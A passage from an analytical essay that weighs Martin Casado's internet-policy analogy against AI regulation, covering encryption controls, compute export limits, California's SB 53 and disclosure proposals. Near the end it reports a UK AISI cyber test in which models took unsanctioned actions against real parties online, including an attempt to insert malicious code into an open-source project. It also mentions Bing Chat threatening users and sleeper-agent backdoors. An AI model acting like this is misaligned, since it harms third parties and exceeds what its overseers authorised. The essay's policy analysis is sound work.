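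The export limits on encryption changed what companies built. Netscape made a browser with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for everyone else. GAO had listed encryption in 1989 as a possible way to make the internet safer, so the policy held back a defence. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000. Fifteen years later, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old, weak keys.

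A second attempt to control encryption failed sooner. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while two government agencies each held part of the key, so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. Private companies did not have to use it, and few did. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the mechanism that gave the government access.

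Casado acknowledges this history in his *Fortune* essay, where he lists attempts to "regulate math" and to put backdoors in phones or cryptography among policies that have failed every time and might weaken security. The record on encryption largely supports him. But he told Labenz a different story, in which the country debated the matter and decided to leave the technology alone. The country spent much of the decade trying to control encryption before it gave up most of those controls.

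The same essay praises "extending lawful intercept to compute systems" as an improvement in regulation. Lawful intercept means wiretapping with legal authority, usually a court order. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) required telephone companies to build networks that could be wiretapped this way. The law did not let police demand a particular design, and it exempted internet information services. But in 2005 regulators extended the duty to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary network. This was development regulation, because the duty applied to every network, whatever its customers used it for.

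It is hard to approve of CALEA and also hold that backdoors always fail, even though CALEA does not require a company to decrypt messages when it lacks the key. Anyone who gets control of a built-in way to listen can use it. In October 2024, two months before Casado's essay appeared, journalists reported that Chinese hackers had entered American telecommunications networks and reached systems that carriers used for court-ordered wiretaps.

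### Limits on computing power

"We had size limits on compute in the late 90s," Casado said on Sriram Krishnan's podcast in August 2024, calling them "such a laughably bad idea that just basically went away". He was apparently referring to export controls on high-performance computers. From January 1996 the United States sorted countries into four groups. Close allies could buy any computer, and countries under embargo could buy almost none. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to the third group, which included China, Russia and India. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and repeatedly raised the limit for civilian buyers there.

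| Date of change | Licence limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. It had to rise because ordinary processors kept getting faster, and a limit meant for supercomputers began to cover common business machines. In 1999 Apple advertised that the government classed one of its desktop computers as a weapon. Foreign buyers could also link many small computers to do the work of a large one.

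These figures support Casado's complaint that fixed compute limits quickly go out of date. They are less useful for judging SB 1047, because the 1990s limits restricted foreign sales. An American company could build or buy a computer of any speed at home without a licence or a safety plan, so the country never tested a compute threshold for domestic development.

The government changed the limits' unit of measurement in 2006 but kept the controls. In October 2022 it added new ones on advanced chips for China, again using performance thresholds. Four months after dismissing the earlier limits, Casado wrote that export restrictions on chips had had "limited but likely positive outcomes". A difference in supply could explain the two views. Many companies could assemble a fast computer from ordinary parts in the 1990s, whereas only a few factories can make the most advanced AI chips. But in that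 case a compute limit can work when few suppliers control the hardware, and the idea is not laughable. The export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models in June 2026 belong to the same branch of law.

### What the approach produced

Casado credits the decision to keep the internet open with driving growth for the next 20 years. GAO counted just over 60,000 host computers in early 1989, and by the middle of 2000 there were more than 90 million. Light rules on commerce and Section 230 probably helped, as did public funding of the early network and the falling price of personal computers. We can't compare this growth with what would have happened in the US under stricter software rules.

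Security did much worse. One of the bugs Morris exploited was a buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and the excess overwrites its instructions. Fourteen years later, Slammer used the same type of flaw in Microsoft's database software and infected roughly 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. This was four months before Clinton's deadline for protecting critical infrastructure. Microsoft had released a fix six months before the attack, but many customers had not installed it, so better products alone would not have solved the problem. The market also produced some improvement without a new law. In January 2002, Bill Gates had told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features.

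Software makers had little legal reason to do more about security. Software licences usually disclaim responsibility for flaws, and American courts have generally enforced those disclaimers. Existing law did govern software, as Casado says, but it left users to bear most of the cost of insecure products.

In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, the Biden administration concluded that voluntary measures had brought real improvements to critical infrastructure, but that the lack of mandatory requirements had left security inadequate and inconsistent. It also said that the market often rewarded companies for selling vulnerable products. It asked Congress to make software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, with protection for those that followed secure development practices. Congress passed no such law before Biden left office. The strategy was still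 partly consistent with 1990s policy, because Clinton's directive had allowed for regulation if the market failed, and the Biden administration judged that it had.

The European Union went further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024 and covers most software and connected devices sold there. Manufacturers must assess security risks during design, ship products without known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Under the act's timetable, they had to report actively exploited flaws from 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours, and most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The act exempts open-source software not supplied commercially and places lighter duties on foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use. Treating AI like other software in Europe will therefore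 mean regulating how companies develop it.

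## Whether the internet is a good guide to AI

The internet policy of the 1990s is a good guide to AI policy only if it worked well and AI resembles the internet in the ways that matter. Critics dispute both points. Some say governments waited too long to deal with social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Others say a trained model is fundamentally different from the software that existing law governs.

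### The social media objection

At TechCrunch Disrupt in autumn 2024, Casado's audience raised social media, whose harms few people foresaw and governments were slow to address. He answered that if governments had got social media wrong, they should fix social media. In his *Fortune* essay that December, he listed regret over the slow response to social media among the anxieties he thought were distorting the debate about AI.

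He expanded on this answer in January 2026 on a16z's podcast. Social media was one use of the internet, he said, and even people who think governments were not aggressive enough do not wish internet research had stopped. Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, called it "kind of a fairy tale" that anyone could have known what to regulate in 1998, or even when Facebook was a site for college students.

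In his reply, Casado explains where a rule on social media belongs, but the objection was about timing. Facebook launched in 2004, and the first national ban on social media accounts for under-16s, Australia's, took effect in December 2025. Some evidence of harm was also inside the companies. In 2021 a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research in which some teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Section 230, which Congress passed in the early years of the web, later shielded social networks from many lawsuits.

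Ramaswamy is right that nobody in 1998 could have written a good law on social media as a whole. But that year Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires websites aimed at children to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from anyone under 13. Legislators didn't need to foresee Facebook to write a rule that would later apply to it. Because the act regulates a use of the internet, it supports Casado's view that laws should target uses, but it also weakens the case for waiting to regulate.

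### The California report

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to lead a working group on the most capable AI models. Dawn Song was a senior adviser to the group. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which took no position on any bill. The report recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, in the broader sense of any added risk.

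They differed from Casado on what counts as evidence of such a risk. They accepted simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with history, and noted that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. That example makes their case look stronger than it is, because physicists understand bombs far better than anyone understands AI models. The group itself called model testing immature.

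The group describes the history of the internet as a missed opportunity. Its designers wrote the early protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. There were early warnings, including a 1976 article that documented 339 computer-related crimes with an average loss of $544,000. But policymakers responded to individual incidents, such as the Morris worm, and did not fix the underlying weaknesses. By the time the network was commercial, so many companies and users depended on its design that it was hard to change. The group calls the period when change is still easy a "policy window", and argues that one is open for AI now but may not stay open.

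Casado and the working group therefore draw opposite lessons from the same light regulation, and both describe real effects. But the group's estimate of the cost is poor. It puts the annual damage at "millions of dollars" and consumer losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Neither figure separates the effects of early design from those of later carelessness. The group also does not estimate how much a more secure design would have slowed growth. Its account of the internet's history is a good reason to think about security early, but it does not show that a law passed in 1988 would have made the internet more secure.

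The group acknowledges that AI differs from the internet because developers can test models in isolation and have more control over their release. That makes early safeguards more practical for AI than they were for the internet, though a developer gives up much of that control when it releases a model's weights.

Two other case studies concern companies that hid what they knew. Research in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and tobacco companies' own studies confirmed the harm, but the companies publicly emphasised doubt. The first federal warning label appeared in 1966. In 1968 a study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later made good forecasts of warming, which the company publicly dismissed as speculative. The working group concluded that governments should require companies to disclose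 what they know about risks, and should have outsiders check the information.

The group does not accuse AI companies of similar deceit, and some of these companies have published unwelcome findings. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. But no American law required OpenAI to disclose this.

### What California enacted

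Newsom signed SB 53, Scott Wiener's successor to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year, and send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. The law protects whistleblowers, but it does not require yearly outside audits or a way to shut a model down, and it does not ban the release of a model on grounds of risk.

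SB 53 regulates development, but it meets some of Casado's objections. Its revenue test spares most startups the heaviest duties. It also has a baseline for risk, because it exempts risks from information that a model provides in substantially the same form as a public source, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. But legislators kept the compute threshold. The law therefore covers only the most advanced models, a limitation that Newsom had complained "could give the public a false sense of security" in his earlier veto message, as Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* recounts.

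Enforcement is another weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. California adopted the working group's advice on disclosure more fully than its advice on independent checks.

### Rules that produce evidence

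Disclosure laws have a stronger defence than the analogy with the internet. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote Casado's essay as one of several calls to delay regulation until the evidence improves. They argue that setting the standard of proof too high can make it impossible to meet. Companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to share it, or even to write it down, since a plaintiff could use a frank internal memo in court. If regulators wait for evidence before requiring disclosure, they may never get it. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

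Casper and colleagues separate "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. They argue that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 such measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute, by February 2025, while the European Union had adopted nine.

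This is a good answer to Casado's argument that legislators cannot write a rule for a risk they cannot describe, because they can require incidents to be reported without predicting what the incidents will be. The historical comparison is weaker. Independent researchers had shown that smoking was harmful by the 1950s, so tobacco is an example of an industry resisting proof, not of governments acting before they had it. Climate change is closer to AI, since scientists predicted the damage before they could observe much of it. The paper also invites readers to guess which quotations came from defenders of AI and which from defenders of tobacco or oil. The quotations are strikingly similar, but a request for evidence can be reasonable even if dishonest people have made the same request.

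Casado proposes funding research instead, and the UK's AI Security Institute shows that this can work. Its tests have produced some of the best evidence on cyber risk. But they rely on developers' cooperation, which developers can withdraw, and the institute cannot test a model if the company has kept its existence secret.

### The experts Casado cites

In his essay, Casado claims the support of "a highly respected collection of organized experts", including Song and Li. Five days before the veto, Song, Li and 15 others published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), which shares much of his position. It recommends studying marginal risk and says that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence.

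But on transparency, the experts Casado cites are closer to his critics. They say that transparency requirements for advanced models would help researchers analyse risk, and that a registry of capable models might help too. They want an early warning system because they expect much more powerful and risky models soon. Casado makes no exception for transparency in his essay. He says the country should depart from existing rules only once it understands the marginal risks, so a law designed to reveal those risks would also have to wait.

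Casper and colleagues say the proposal's milestones for research and policy are too vague to use, and complain that five of its authors did not disclose industry ties. One of the five was Li, who cofounded World Labs, a startup that Casado's firm has invested in. The group is therefore not fully independent of Casado, though this doesn't affect whether its recommendations are right.

### The costs of precaution

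Casado's main reply to all these proposals is that acting early also does harm. On the podcast he described existing policy as an equilibrium between safety and innovation, and said that anyone who wants to change it needs a better reason than "maybe it's dangerous". The principle is sound, since a rule that delays a medical advance can lead to deaths, but his evidence for how much harm early action does is much weaker.

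Casado told Cognitive Revolution that the gene-editing technique CRISPR had arrived with some self-policing and little regulation, and had turned out to be very useful. But CRISPR treatments need clinical trials and government approval. Since December 2015 Congress has also barred the Food and Drug Administration from reviewing trials that involve embryos with heritable genetic changes. The ban began three years before a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Congress left laboratory research open but restricted a dangerous use before anyone had tried it, so CRISPR is a good precedent for regulating uses but not for waiting until a risk has been demonstrated.

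Ramaswamy's European example has a similar problem. He said Europe's early AI rules had done great damage and cited Italy's ban on ChatGPT. But Italy's privacy regulator imposed that ban in March 2023 under general data protection law, more than a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force, and lifted it about a month later. The technology-neutral laws that Ramaswamy recommends can therefore disrupt an AI product as abruptly as a law written for AI.

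Casado's evidence about startups comes from his experience as an investor, including the withdrawn offer he described and the engineers who ask him about regulation before joining a company. Legal costs plausibly burden small firms more, but Casado has a stake in the issue, and his anecdotes cannot show how common the problem is or which proposals cause it. Ramaswamy also mentioned some 1,200 state bills, but most bills never become law.

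China does lead in open-weight models, but Casado has not shown that American regulation caused this. SB 1047 never took effect, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and no American law prohibited companies from releasing model weights. The copyright lawsuits that Casado also blamed arise under existing law. He also offered another explanation, that the leader in a technology usually keeps its products proprietary while the runner-up opens its own. China has its own AI rules, including model registration, so a country can regulate AI specifically and still lead in open-weight models. But those rules apply mainly to public services and their content, so they are weak evidence of what liability like SB 1047's would have done.

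### Trained models and ordinary software

Even if light rules were right for the internet, they might be wrong for AI. Nathan Labenz mainly objected that developers cannot reliably predict what a trained model will be able to do. He added that companies put so much work into further training partly to control their models, and that this was "only sort of working". Casado replied that nobody could make computer systems provably correct, and he compared models to the early internet and to programs with hidden backdoors.

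Computer science supports Casado's point about backdoors. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and the same limit applies to detecting backdoors. But engineers can prove things about particular programs. In 2009 researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Nobody has done this for a large language model, partly because nobody can specify how it should behave in every situation.

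Casado's comparison with backdoors is fair for the "sleeper agents" Labenz raised, because in both cases somebody hides the bad behaviour on purpose. The comparison does not cover harmful behaviour that nobody intended. The internet surprised its builders mostly through what people did with it or how its machines interacted. Labenz was worried about a system that observes its surroundings and chooses its own next action, perhaps better than a person would. Casado doubted that models would be good at anything new, and said a system acting in the physical world would have to simulate that world. Neither point rules out a model that acts harmfully online using familiar methods.

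### When no user intended the harm

The UK's AI Security Institute found such a case in July 2026. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, and in ten runs the model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (Constellation Research, *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*). In the most serious incident, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). The project's developer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*).

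The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters against cyber misuse, so the test cannot show how often this would happen in ordinary use. It also does not meet Casado's condition of a system that nobody could contain, because the testers had provided the internet access and could remove it. But nobody had told the model to attack that project. Human error played a clearer part in four separate incidents that Anthropic described, in which testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access but had connected it to the internet by mistake.

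The case is hard to fit into a16z's simplest account of use regulation. Perault compares AI to a hammer because the law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer but does not regulate how companies make hammers. In the institute's test, no person was using the model to attack the project. Even Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers, and that intention was enough to convict him. A criminal law that depends on intent would probably not apply to anyone in the institute's test.

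Civil law offers more options. If the code had caused damage, a court could have asked whether the institute was careless in how it ran the test, or whether Anthropic was careless in training the model. Legislators could make whoever runs an autonomous agent pay for the damage it does, regardless of intent, as the law often does with owners of dangerous animals. Such a rule would still regulate how AI is used, and it would extend the duty Casado accepted for companies that sell calling agents.

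However, the people who run an agent control only part of the risk. They can limit its access, but they usually cannot retrain it and may not know how it behaved in the developer's tests. Under existing law, a court hearing a negligence claim against the developer would examine those tests and the model's safeguards. It would therefore judge how the company built the model, but only after someone had been harmed.

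A disclosure law could give users some of this information earlier. SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a catastrophic risk, but according to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. A developer whose model attempted a similar attack might not have to report it if the intended victim rejected the code in time.
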